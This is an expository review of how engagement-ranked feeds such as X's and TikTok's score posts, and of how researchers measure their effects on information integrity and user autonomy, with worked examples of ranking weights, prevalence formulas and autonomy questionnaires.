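# Information Integrity and User Autonomy as Measured Harms of Engagement-Ranked Platforms

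## How engagement-ranked feeds work

Engagement-based ranking orders posts on a social media or video platform by the predicted probability that a particular user will click, watch, like, share or reply. Most major platforms arrange their main feeds this way. The older chronological feed lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

Critics say that engagement-based ranking damages information integrity and user autonomy, among other harms, and researchers now measure both. Information integrity is the accuracy and reliability of the information people see and of the beliefs they form from it, and some definitions add diversity of sources and civility. User autonomy is a person's ability to decide, by their own considered wishes, what they see, how long they use a service and what they come to want. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of what the ranking software does.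 X (called Twitter until July 2023) is the most detailed public example because the company has released large parts of its code.

### One request on X in 2023

According to a March 2023 Twitter blog post, when a user opens the For You timeline, the app's main feed, the software first narrows hundreds of millions of posts to about 1,500 candidates. Users were posting about 500 million tweets a day at the time. On average, half of the feed comes from accounts the user follows. A model called Real Graph estimates how likely the user is to interact with each of these accounts, and the feed includes more posts from those with higher estimates. The other half comes from accounts the user doesn't follow. Some of these posts are chosen because people the user follows, or people with similar tastes, reacted to them. More are chosen by comparing numerical profiles of users and posts. One system that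 does this, SimClusters, sorts users and posts into 145,000 communities and identifies what is popular in each.

A light filter reduces the computation needed by discarding weak candidates before the computationally heavy step. The filter is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that converts a few facts about a post into a probability. Twitter's description puts the filter before the pool reaches 1,500, while Li and Gao (2026), who rebuilt the system from the published code in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, put it after. This difference does not affect what follows.

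The remaining candidates go to a neural network with about 48 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The network takes in thousands of facts about the user, the author and the post, and it produces ten probabilities for each candidate, one for each kind of engagement. Twitter trained it continuously on what users had done with earlier posts. A formula then turns the probabilities into a single score:

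S = Σₖ wₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that this user will take action k, and wₖ is the weight the company gives to that action. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Li and Gao point out that the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the company's judgment of what each reaction is worth.

Take two invented posts and only these three actions:

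| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.005 | 0.0675 | 0.02 | 0.270 |
| Score | | | 0.3175 | | 0.305 |

Post A ranks above post B, although the user is four times as likely to reply to B. Because the formula only adds, a high chance of a like can make up for a low chance of a reply. Li and Gao think this favours low-credibility sources, which are accounts or websites that expert ratings or fact-checkers list as repeatedly publishing false or misleading claims.

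Some weights are negative. According to a table from the software vendor PostEverywhere, the 2023 formula assigned a weight of −74 to negative feedback and −369 to a report. If the network estimated a one in 10,000 chance that this user would report post A, A's score would drop by 0.0369 and fall below B's.

After scoring, Twitter applied further filters and rules for balance and variety, then mixed in advertisements and suggested accounts to follow. The whole process ran about 5 billion times a day and took under 1.5 seconds on average.

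### What X has published since

Twitter's 2023 code release was incomplete. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that the code did not include the weights, which Twitter had to publish separately because engineers change them often and store them elsewhere. The company withheld the trained models, which it could not release without exposing users' data. Outsiders could therefore read how the calculation worked but could not run it or explain why a particular person saw a particular post.

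A large update in 2025 left similar gaps. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced each decision behind the finished timeline back through the code and found 13 points at which the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The update also brought in Grok, the company's language model, to help moderate, label and rank posts, but X did not publish Grok's instructions or internal numbers. The filtering and ranking parts were among the hardest to inspect.

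On January 10, 2026, Elon Musk, the owner of X, promised to open-source its current feed-ranking system within a week and to do so again every four weeks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the announcement of the release to January 20. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, now predicted engagement. According to X's description of the code, the final score was still a weighted combination of these predictions. But VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reported that developers who examined the code did not find the values of the weights.

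The weights were released on August 13, 2026, along with the code for filtering posts and training the model. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, lists the weights. The table shows them beside PostEverywhere's figures for 2023, with a dash where a list has no separate figure.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
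| Repost | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author engages with | 75 | – |
| Quote, or sending by direct message | – | 5 |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
| Copying the link to share it | – | 20 |
| Negative feedback ("not interested") | −74 | −43.2 |
| Blocking the author | – | −31.2 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

With the reply weight at 5, post A from the example scores 0.275 and post B scores 0.135, so a near tie becomes a wide lead for the post that people like without replying. However, JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a technical walk-through of the release, found that the reply weight rises to 20 for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. In that case, B would outscore A by 0.435 to 0.35.

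The August weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has already collected. They were widely misread to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. Antipov writes that X added a note to the code the next day to explain the difference. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a large weight it would have little effect on the ranking.

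The system then adjusts the summed score in several ways. For instance, a post from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 75% of its score, and each additional post by the same author loses more than the last. Because of these adjustments, a weight alone is not enough to predict how widely a post will spread.

X has kept changing the weights it gives to user actions. In early December 2026, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who reads each release, put the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72. This is one person's reading of the code, but it fits the general pattern. The changes matter for the evidence because a study of X measures the ranking in use during the study, and most published research predates the current system.

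### Feeds that learn from watching

Likes, replies and follows are explicit signals, which users give on purpose, usually knowing that others or the platform will see them. Platforms also record implicit signals, such as how long a video plays before the user swipes it away. TikTok relies heavily on these. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) explains that newcomers to most social networks start by choosing whom to follow, whereas TikTok's For You page starts inferring their interests from what they watch and skip. TikTok advises users that the best way to shape the feed is "to simply use and enjoy the app". They can also use a "Not Interested" button, found in the share menu or by long-pressing the video.

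Users of such a feed therefore cannot easily avoid giving it instructions. Someone who watches a video of a fight to the end because it is hard to look away sends much the same signal as someone who enjoyed it. Narayanan made this point about X in 2023 and was glad that its formula apparently had no term for pausing over a post while scrolling, though it did reward clicking into a conversation and staying for two minutes. By August 2026 the formula did count viewing time, so X now differs from TikTok only in degree. JOPR found a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing, which means 25 seconds add 0.1 to a post's score, as much as a 20% chance of a like.

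### Revealed and stated preferences

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what a person's choices imply that they want. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preferences. If a user clicks on, watches or replies to a post, the platform assumes that the user wanted it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected evidence of both kinds of preference on Twitter. They showed 806 users tweets from their own timelines and asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

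What people engage with can differ from what they say they want. Twitter's internal experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with a chronological one, but this doesn't necessarily mean they preferred ranking. People also slow down to look at car crashes, though few would ask to see more of them. One explanation is that quick, habitual reactions drive much of what people do online, while a survey question gives them a moment to reflect.

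Stated preferences have weaknesses too. People may give the answer that flatters them, or fail to foresee what they will enjoy. A gap between what users do and what they say they want is therefore a reason to suspect, but not proof, that a feed is working against their considered wishes.

### Why a harm claim needs a baseline

Suppose 6 of every 100 posts in a ranked feed come from low-credibility sources. The ranking may not be the cause, since the user may have chosen to follow those sources. To isolate the ranking's effect, a researcher needs to compare the feed with a baseline, the feed the same person would otherwise have seen. If the baseline contains 4 such posts per 100, the ranking has multiplied exposure by 1.5. This ratio is a simple measure of amplification, or how much more exposure a kind of content gets under a ranking than under the baseline.

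Milli and colleagues recount how studies found that YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which points at least partly to viewers' own demand. Before those studies, skipping the comparison had misled many commentators into believing that YouTube's recommendations drew viewers step by step towards political extremes.

Researchers usually use the chronological feed as the baseline, mostly for practical reasons. Its rule is simple enough to reproduce, it reflects the user's choice of accounts, and on Twitter users could switch to it. Bekavac and Mayer note that the EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

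Newest-first is also a ranking rule, so a chronological feed does not show what people would see without interference. It gives more exposure to accounts that post constantly and to posts published shortly before the user opens the app. It also normally leaves out strangers' posts, so comparing it with a For You feed mixes the effect of reordering posts with the effect of adding new ones. The list of followed accounts may partly reflect years of recommendations. Milli and colleagues note that if the ranked feed has more emotional posts than the chronological one, users may prefer the more emotional posts of the people they follow and have no way to ask for them. Their study therefore surveyed users as well as comparing feeds.

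X began ranking its Following feed as well, according to a November 2025 news report cited in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026). Anyone who uses that feed as a baseline now has to check that its posts are in chronological order.

### Reading the experiments

People who choose a chronological feed differ from people who don't. They may be more interested in news, or more worried about their habits, and a plain comparison would mix up those differences with the effect of the feed. Researchers avoid this by assigning feeds at random. With enough participants, the groups are then alike on average in every other respect, including those nobody measured, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the assignment.

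Participants do not always do as researchers ask. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people to use a chronological feed and 600 comply. If the switch raises a score by 5 points for those 600 and does nothing for the other 400, the average rise across all 1,000 is 3 points. This average is the effect of assignment, or intention-to-treat effect, and most field experiments report it first. Counting only the 600 would reintroduce selection bias, because people who comply are not a random sample. Researchers can recover the 5-point effect by dividing the 3 points by the 60% who complied, if the request changed nothing for the people who ignored it.

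Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so they often report effects in standard deviations (SD). This is the typical spread of an outcome across people, or across posts. If scores on a knowledge test have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2 points. For an outcome with a bell-shaped distribution, an increase of 0.1 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, and 0.5 SD moves them to about the 69th. Milli and colleagues report that tweets in the ranked timeline expressed 0.47 SD more anger than those in the chronological timeline, based on the spread of anger ratings in the chronological timeline.

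Studies usually express the uncertainty in each estimate as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect if the study were repeated many times. An interval from −0.02 to 0.06 SD includes zero, so the study has not detected an effect. But it has not ruled out a small average effect, which may matter on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

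A limit of random assignment particular to social media is that it can measure what happens to a person who switches feeds, but cannot directly measure what would happen if the whole platform switched. When a few thousand people switch, everyone else keeps the old feed, and people who post go on writing what does well under the old ranking.

### From ranking to harm

The claim that engagement ranking harms information integrity assumes that ranking changes what people are exposed to, and that this exposure changes what they believe. Comparing a ranked feed with its baseline can test whether exposure changes, but not whether beliefs do, because people may scroll past a false post, or read it and not believe it. Testing the effect on beliefs requires measuring them, preferably after random assignment.

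The claim about autonomy is that ranking changes users' behaviour, and that this change leads to a loss of control. Platforms can measure behaviour precisely because their systems record clicks and viewing time. But an extra half hour on an app is a loss of control only if the person would, on reflection, have wanted to stop, and viewing logs don't contain that information. The system also uses what users do today to predict what to show them tomorrow. If the feed gradually changes what they want, their later choices will seem to confirm that its predictions were right.

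## How information integrity is defined and measured

The term "information integrity" comes from information security. According to Yadav et al., scholars in that field used it for the quality of information in a limited system, such as an organisation's database. Most agreed that the core criteria were accuracy, reliability and consistency. A database's owner can check its records, but a social media feed mixes news, jokes, opinions and rumours from a huge number of authors. Official bodies have since extended the term to feeds, but they define it in different ways.

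### Official definitions

The United Nations' 2023 policy brief, *Information Integrity on Digital Platforms*, defined information integrity as "the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information", which is close to the term's older meaning. Its Global Principles for Information Integrity (United Nations, 2024) described a "pluralistic information space" that champions human rights, peaceful societies and a sustainable future. Bot Populi's *UN Global Principles on Information Integrity*, a critique of the 2024 document, contrasts the two versions and calls the term highly contested. The later wording describes a political goal, and researchers must choose some part of it to count before they can measure it.

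The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity*, adopted in December 2024, treats integrity as the result of a good information environment, meaning one that gives people access to accurate, reliable, evidence-based and plural sources, exposes them to diverse ideas, and helps them make informed choices. Informed choice overlaps with user autonomy. The OECD has also suggested that a more uniform definition might make measurement easier.

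The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, covers generative AI and focuses on how people can check information. It describes high-integrity information as accurate and reliable. Such information also separates fact from opinion, acknowledges uncertainty and can be traced to its original source, so a true rumour with no source has low integrity.

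The European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) defines "Disinformation" rather than information integrity. The term covers falsehoods that people share in good faith, deliberate deception, influence operations and foreign interference. It excludes misleading advertising, satire, clearly identified partisan commentary and reporting errors, even errors that mislead millions of readers.

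### Narrow and wide senses

Information integrity, in the narrow sense, is the accuracy of what people see and believe. The broad sense also includes diversity of sources, civility and an accurate perception of what other people think. A change to a feed can improve integrity in one sense but not the other. For example, removing insults but leaving polite falsehoods makes a feed more civil but no more accurate.

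Surveys that measure the share of views going to misleading content mostly use the narrow sense, as do laboratory experiments on belief. Simulations such as Li and Gao's also use it, although they classify posts by source. Among audits, which record what live feeds show, some count links to low-credibility sites, and others count hostile posts or distinct sources. Field experiments that switch off or replace a platform's ranking often combine the two senses, measuring both exposure to unreliable news and hostility between political groups.

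| Measure | Calculation | Data needed | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-credibility share | Links to listed sites ÷ all links | Links and a credibility list | Narrow |
| Prevalence | Views of misleading posts ÷ all views | View counts and a label for each post | Narrow |
| Amplification | Exposure under the ranking ÷ exposure under the baseline | Both feeds, ideally for the same users | Either |
| Misinformation premium | Interactions per post per 1,000 followers: low-credibility accounts ÷ credible accounts | Public counts and two lists of accounts | Narrow |
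| Hostility | Average hostility rating of posts | Ratings by readers or software | Wide |
| News knowledge | Correct answers ÷ questions | A quiz | Narrow |
| Belief accuracy | Average rating of true statements − average rating of false ones | A survey | Narrow |
| Norm gap | Perceived share − actual share | Surveys of two groups | Wide |

### Labelling posts by their source

Many large studies use a list of website ratings and give each post the rating of the site it links to, instead of checking posts individually. *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation* (2020) used this method because individual articles are difficult to judge, and scored each user by the fraction of their links that led to listed sites. Source ratings are also available immediately. Li and Gao point out that when a platform recommends a new post, nobody has yet judged its claims.

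*Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) classified tweets about COVID-19 and climate change by the credibility of the websites they linked to. It used scores for 11,520 websites, on a scale from 0 to 1, that combined several sets of ratings. It counted 87,769 tweets linking to sites at 0.4 or below as low-credibility and 187,643 tweets linking to sites at 0.6 or above as high-credibility.

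Using a list of low-credibility sites to count misleading posts can miss some misleading posts and include accurate ones. In a hypothetical example, a user views 100 posts about public affairs, and 25 of them are misleading. Ten of the 100 link to sites on the list. Six of these ten are misleading, but the other four are accurate, perhaps because the site copied a news agency's story. The remaining 19 misleading posts are ordinary users' own words, videos and screenshots, with no link to a listed site. A researcher who relies on the list will report that 10% of the posts are misleading, when the true figure is 25%.

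Missing links are a serious limitation. Li and Gao could label only about 2.2% of the records in their collection of posts about the 2024 US election, so their comparison of credible and less credible posts covers a small part of the discussion.

An article's credibility can also differ widely from its site's. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) tested a method that rates websites from samples of their articles, and it rated 11 of 91 sites incorrectly. For three of these sites (twitchy.com, foxnews.com and facebook.com), the method had only one article each, and it rated two of the three as highly credible when their reference rating was low. Facebook.com also shows the weakness of site ratings, since no single score can describe a site where millions of people publish.

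Lists also differ in which sites they include. *CRED-1* (2026) merged one list of 825 websites with another of 2,040 and found only 193 on both. One list's criteria included satire and biased sites, while the other's covered sites with poor factual reporting. Lists also go out of date. The 2020 study of partisanship used a 2017 list that was current for its data, because many of the sites had since become inactive and newer lists would have missed them.

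These errors matter less when researchers compare two feeds than when they estimate the total amount of falsehood. If the list is wrong by the same proportion in both feeds, the ratio between them is still correct. But if a ranked feed contains more videos from strangers and fewer links than the chronological feed, the list will miss more of its falsehoods, and the ranking will look better than it is.

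### Labelling posts claim by claim

The alternative is to have people check what each post claims. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, by a group of fact-checkers and researchers, applied this method to posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Professional fact-checkers gave each post one of nine labels. Four of the labels removed posts from the analysis, for example because they were irrelevant or deleted. The other five were:

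- **Mis/disinformation:** the post states or clearly implies a verifiably false or misleading claim that may cause public harm.
- **Credible:** it gives accurate information on an important public matter.
- **Unverifiable:** it cannot be judged true or false, usually because it is an opinion.
- **Borderline:** it supports a misleading narrative without necessarily containing a falsehood.
- **Abusive:** it contains hate speech, insults, spam or incitement, but no misinformation.

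The fact-checkers did not try to judge whether authors meant to deceive, because a single post rarely reveals this.

Labels of this kind can cover the unlinked videos and screenshots that a source list misses, but they are expensive. The project collected about 3.3 million posts and aimed to label 500 for each platform in each country, or 12,000 in all. A second fact-checker independently reviewed a fifth of the sample, and the two agreed on 85% of those posts. One common disagreement was whether a post was credible or unverifiable. This hardly affects the misinformation estimate, because the calculation combines those two categories.

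Other labelling errors do shift the result. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) examined the project's first round of data, from spring 2025. It used posts that two people had checked to correct the labels on posts that only a junior fact-checker had seen. The correction raised the estimate on all six platforms (on YouTube, from 6.8% to 8.3%), which suggests that the junior fact-checkers missed more misinformation than they wrongly flagged.

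Accurate statements can also mislead, which is a harder problem. Science Feedback cites research finding that accurate but deceptive content about vaccines can increase vaccine hesitancy more than posts flagged as misinformation, because it is more common. A measure that counts only false claims would miss most of that effect.

### Anger and hostility in place of accuracy

Many studies of feeds measure anger or hostility instead of accuracy, partly because readers or software can rate a post's tone in seconds without researching its claims. In theory, tone is also linked to accuracy. Li and Gao cite studies in which people spread false content by sharing it emotionally, with little thought, so a feed that favours emotional posts might also favour false ones.

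Anger and hostility are only loosely connected to misinformation. An accurate report of a massacre may make readers furious, and much misinformation is calm in tone. Health was the largest topic in Science Feedback's sample, accounting for about 43% of the misleading posts. Typical claims were that lemon detoxifies the body or that essential oils cure cancer. In one YouTube video with 61,700 views, an AI-generated "doctor" said that honey raises testosterone. A measure of hostility would probably classify these posts as harmless.

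Milli and colleagues found that anger was 0.47 SD higher in Twitter's ranked timeline. This is good evidence about civility, which belongs to the wide sense of information integrity, but it leaves open whether the ranked timeline was less accurate. If anger and falsehood had a weak correlation across posts, such as 0.2, the rise in anger would predict a rise in falsehood of only about 0.09 SD. Even that rise might not occur if the ranking favoured angry posts that were true.

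### Prevalence and the choice of denominator

Prevalence counts views, so a falsehood that a million people see weighs more than one that ten people see:

Prevalence = total views of misleading posts ÷ total views of all posts in the chosen body of content

Labelling every post is impossible, so Science Feedback drew a sample in which a post's chance of selection was proportional to its views. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be selected as one with 10,000. The unweighted percentage of misleading posts in the sample therefore estimates their share of views.

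Prevalence depends heavily on the chosen body of content. The user in the earlier example viewed 100 posts about public affairs, 25 of them misleading. Suppose the user also viewed 900 posts about sport, music and friends, none of them misleading. Prevalence is then 25% of public-affairs views or 2.5% of all 1,000 views. Both figures are correct, but the first describes how reliable the feed is on public affairs and the second how much of the whole feed is misleading.

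Science Feedback's main formula uses a third denominator:

P = M ÷ (M + C + U) × 100

Here M, C and U are the numbers of posts with the labels mis/disinformation, credible and unverifiable. Borderline and abusive posts do not count at all, which pushes the percentage up. A second formula adds them to both the top and the bottom and calls the result "problematic" content. If 20 of the user's 75 other public-affairs posts are borderline or abusive, the same viewing gives four different answers:

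| Posts counted as harmful | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 misleading | 1,000 views of any kind | 2.5% |
| 25 misleading | 100 views on public affairs | 25% |
| 25 misleading | 80 misleading, credible or unverifiable | 31% |
| 45 misleading, borderline or abusive | 100 views on public affairs | 45% |

Published figures differ in the same way. For TikTok in spring 2025, Amarasinghe and colleagues calculated a prevalence of 20.1% with the main formula and 11.2% as a share of all posts that fact-checkers labelled. Neither figure is an estimate for all of TikTok, because the researchers searched for posts on chosen topics and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones.

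The project used about 100 search terms per language. Half were neutral, such as "migrants", and the rest were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". Fact-checkers dropped a term from the second group if its first 20 search results contained no viral misinformation. The sample therefore probably contains more misleading posts than a random selection on the same topics would, and weighting by views does not fully correct for this.

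Amarasinghe and colleagues tested how much the choice of terms matters by redrawing the list at random many times, repeating some terms and omitting others. TikTok's 95% confidence interval widened from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5%. Labelling errors added much less uncertainty. Because the test only resampled terms already on the list, it does not show what results an entirely different list would have produced.

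### Amplification and engagement per follower

Prevalence describes what people see, whatever the cause. Amplification, the ratio of exposure under the ranking to exposure under the baseline, isolates the effect of ranking. "Exposure" can mean either a share of the feed or a number of posts, and the two can give different ratios. If ranking raises the share of low-credibility posts from 4% to 6%, amplification is 1.5. But if the ranked feed also keeps the person on the app for longer and shows 150 posts a day instead of 100, the number of low-credibility posts rises from four to nine, a factor of 2.25. A large ratio can also describe a tiny change, since an increase from one post in 1,000 to two is an amplification of 2.

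Outside researchers often cannot see both feeds, so some use public data on likes, comments and shares instead. Science Feedback calculates a "misinformation premium" by dividing the average interactions per post per 1,000 followers for low-credibility accounts by the same figure for high-credibility accounts. On TikTok the figures were 27 and 12.7, which gives a premium of about 2.1.

The premium, which Science Feedback treats as an indicator of algorithmic amplification, is calculated without a baseline feed and would also rise if people reacted more often to the misleading posts they saw. It also depends on the high-credibility accounts used for comparison, which were mostly professional media and scientific institutions. A third group, often accounts sharing opinions, fitted neither category. On TikTok this group received 38.2 interactions per post per 1,000 followers, three times the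 high-credibility figure, and on Instagram, LinkedIn and X it had a higher rate than the low-credibility accounts. Part of the premium may therefore reflect how rarely people react to institutional news, rather than an effect of falsehood.

Dividing by followers is also a problem because recommendations can show a post to people who don't follow its author. Some accounts entered the study because they were among the 50 most viewed on their platform in a given language. A small account can reach that list only if its posts are seen by many people who don't follow it, which also raises its interactions per follower. To address this, Science Feedback compared accounts of similar size and also used a separate list that fact-checkers had drawn up before the data collection. The premium generally remained in both checks, so account size and selection are unlikely to explain all of it.

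### Beliefs about facts and about other people

To measure belief accuracy, researchers ask people to rate the accuracy of true and false statements, such as headlines, and subtract the average rating of the false ones from that of the true ones. If someone gives true headlines an average of 3.1 out of 4 and false headlines 2.2, the score is 0.9. Looking only at false headlines can be misleading, because a person who becomes suspicious of everything might lower both averages by 0.3, believing fewer falsehoods but being no better at telling them from the truth.

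The choice of survey statements is a common source of error. A survey about elections, for example, would miss false beliefs about vaccines that people picked up from a feed. Some respondents guess or give the answer that suits their political side. A low score on a news quiz may mean that people saw little news rather than false news. Offering "don't know" as an answer helps separate ignorance from false belief.

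The norm gap measures error in people's beliefs about other people. If supporters of one party estimate that 40% of the other party's supporters approve of political violence, and a survey of those supporters finds that 10% do, the gap is 30 percentage points. A feed can widen the gap by showing real but unusual extremists every day. Fact-checking individual posts would not detect this harm, because none of the posts has to be false.

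Both halves of the calculation are imperfect. People tend to overestimate small percentages on any subject, and those who approve of violence may not admit it in a survey. If researchers assign feeds at random, these errors should affect each group about equally, so the difference between one group's gap and another's is more trustworthy than the size of either gap.

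## How user autonomy is defined and measured

Studies of user autonomy depend heavily on how researchers define it, because nobody has a record of what a user would want on reflection, whereas a fact-checker can compare a post with the facts. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023), a review of research on human-computer interaction, found that researchers used "autonomy" and "agency" for things as different as a feeling of control, material independence and personal identity.

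Research on feeds mainly defines autonomy in three ways: as acting on desires one endorses on reflection, as freedom from manipulation, and as a psychological need to feel that one's actions are one's own. A user can be autonomous under one definition but not another.

### Acting on desires one endorses

Philosophers usually describe autonomy as self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* connects the value of autonomy to not being at war with oneself. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin explained self-government by distinguishing first-order from second-order desires. A first-order desire is for a thing, such as another video, while a second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as the wish to stop craving videos late at night.

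On this view, people act autonomously when they act on desires that they endorse on reflection. Two users who each watch for an hour can therefore differ in autonomy, because one may endorse the desire to watch while the other wishes it would go away. *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) argues that recommenders may respond to what engages people without leaving them room to consider which desires they want to have.

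Killmister's *The Woody Allen Puzzle* lists three meanings of endorsing a desire: wanting to have it, regarding it as a reason to act, or not feeling alienated from it. A tired parent may think that relaxing is a good reason to watch clips and still wish that something else were as relaxing. A survey that measures only one kind of endorsement could classify this parent as endorsing the desire to watch or not, depending on which kind it measures.

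### Freedom from manipulation

People can also endorse a desire that someone else caused them to have. *A unifying framework to understand digital autonomy* therefore requires both that people can pursue their current goals and that those goals are free from manipulation. Suppose a cycling fan's feed gradually introduces betting tips until the fan wants to gamble on races. Better search tools would help the fan find a bet, which satisfies the first condition but not the second.

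Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, contrast two families of theory. In internalist theories, including Frankfurt's, autonomy depends on whether people act on motives they recognise as their own. In externalist theories, it depends on whether people respond to reasons that others could also recognise, such as the likely costs of a bet. Externalists can say that a contented gambler lacks autonomy, which is harder for internalists to say. But externalists then need a principled way to distinguish manipulation from the ordinary influence of upbringing and circumstances.

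Influence is also a matter of degree. *Recommender Systems and Autonomy*, by Djeffal, Hitrova and Magrani, describes a range from small nudges, which steer people without removing options, to planned and targeted manipulation. Every platform influences its users to some degree, because any feed has to put some post first.

### Autonomy as a psychological need

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to do well. Competence is feeling effective, and relatedness is feeling connected to others. Autonomy in this theory is the feeling of volition and choice over what one does. It does not require independence, so a person who gladly follows a friend's recommendation can feel fully autonomous.

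The theory also grades people's motives. *Designing for Sustained Motivation* (2024) describes the User Motivation Inventory, a questionnaire for interactive systems that covers six kinds of motive. They range from enjoyment of the activity itself and reasons that fit a person's identity or values, through guilt and outside pressure, to having no real reason at all. A user who opens an app because friends will be offended by a late reply scores differently from one who enjoys the conversation, although the platform's logs may look the same for both.

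Dietrich, Arenz and Reinecke (2026) review research on digital technology in *What Constitutes Experiences of Autonomy in Digital Technology Use?* and propose separating the experience of autonomy into two components, control and authenticity. Control depends mainly on what the technology allows, while authenticity depends on whether the use feels true to oneself. The distinction is useful for feeds because a platform can add buttons and settings without making anyone's viewing feel more authentic.

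### Varshney's proposal and later work

Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, noted that computer scientists were developing mathematical measures of fairness and privacy but had none for respect for autonomy. Varshney proposed borrowing one from self-determination theory, such as the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a questionnaire that Netta Weinstein, Andrew Przybylski and Richard Ryan published in 2012. The index has three parts: self-congruence (acting in line with one's values), interest-taking (being curious about one's own reactions) and low susceptibility to control.

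Psychologists use the index to measure a personality trait. Varshney suggested averaging it over a recommender's users and treating the average as a measure of the system. If user i scores aᵢ and there are N users, the system's score is:

A = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ

Other researchers had already used the index this way to assess new technologies for older adults. Varshney added that designers could train recommenders towards such a goal using human feedback, as AI developers had done with language models. The paper left open whether a purely mathematical definition could replace surveys.

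The average score among an app's users may not reflect harm caused by the app, because people who already feel autonomous may prefer certain apps. Randomly assigning users to two rankings would solve this problem, but a trait is fairly stable by definition, so a few weeks with a different feed might hardly change the score. A system trained on the score could also raise it by making users feel more in control without giving them more control.

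Researchers later developed questionnaires about particular technologies. *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction across different spheres* (Burnell, Peters and colleagues, 2023) revised and tested scales for four levels of experience: the interface, a task such as posting a video, a broader behaviour such as keeping up with friends, and life as a whole. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7. The statements include one about being able to customise the app, at the interface level, and one that the app "makes it harder to find time to pursue what matters to me", at the life level. The scales score satisfaction and frustration separately because an app can both give people new freedoms and hinder them.

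In the second of two studies, 9% of TikTok users scored above the midpoint for both autonomy satisfaction with the interface and autonomy frustration in life, as did 5% of Facebook users. This supports the idea that an app can be easy to control and still crowd out the rest of a person's life. However, the figure was also 5% for Blackboard, a learning platform that universities typically require students to use, so the pattern is not limited to engagement-ranked feeds.

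In the same data, star ratings and usage appear to be poor substitutes for asking users about autonomy. Across the four technologies in the study, the correlation between autonomy frustration in life and an app's star rating was only −0.19. Need scores also correlated at most weakly with how often people used the technology. A company that tracked only ratings and usage could easily overlook users who felt its app took time from things they cared about.

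These surveys cover whole apps, so they cannot separate the effect of ranking from those of friends, notifications or video length. In *Empirical Insights into Preference Manipulation*, Rystrøm observed that Varshney's paper and several others focused on why recommenders should protect autonomy and preferences, with little empirical analysis of whether recommenders changed those preferences.

### Eight measures

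Researchers can choose among at least eight kinds of measure, which record quite different things.

| Measure | What researchers record | Closest account |
|---|---|---|
| Need questionnaires | Ratings of autonomy satisfaction and frustration | Psychological need |
| Sense of Agency Scale | Agreement with 11 statements about control | Psychological need (felt control) |
| Time-estimation error | Estimated − actual session length | Psychological need (felt control, indirectly) |
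| Unwanted share | Posts the user does not want ÷ posts shown | Reflective endorsement |
| Response to disinterest | Fall in similar posts after the user rejects some | Reflective endorsement, if the signal is considered |
| Overrun | Actual − intended time | Reflective endorsement |
| Willingness to pay for limits | Money a user gives up to restrict later use | Reflective endorsement |
| Preference shift | Change in choices, compared with another group | Freedom from manipulation |

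Need questionnaires measure feelings well but are likely to miss hidden influence, because people who don't notice they are being manipulated would not report it. Djeffal and colleagues cite research in which internet users knew about the role of algorithms but remained confident of their own autonomy and did not take into account how the algorithms might affect them.

*The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) measures a more basic feeling, that of being the one who acts. The psychologists wrote 36 statements and kept 11. Some cover positive agency ("I am in full control of what I do"), and the rest cover its absence, such as feeling like a remote-controlled robot. The scale is designed to measure general beliefs, without reference to any situation, and people's answers were fairly stable over two months (correlations of 0.78 and 0.74 for the two halves). That stability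 helps in comparing people, but it may mean that the scale misses the effect of a short session on a feed.

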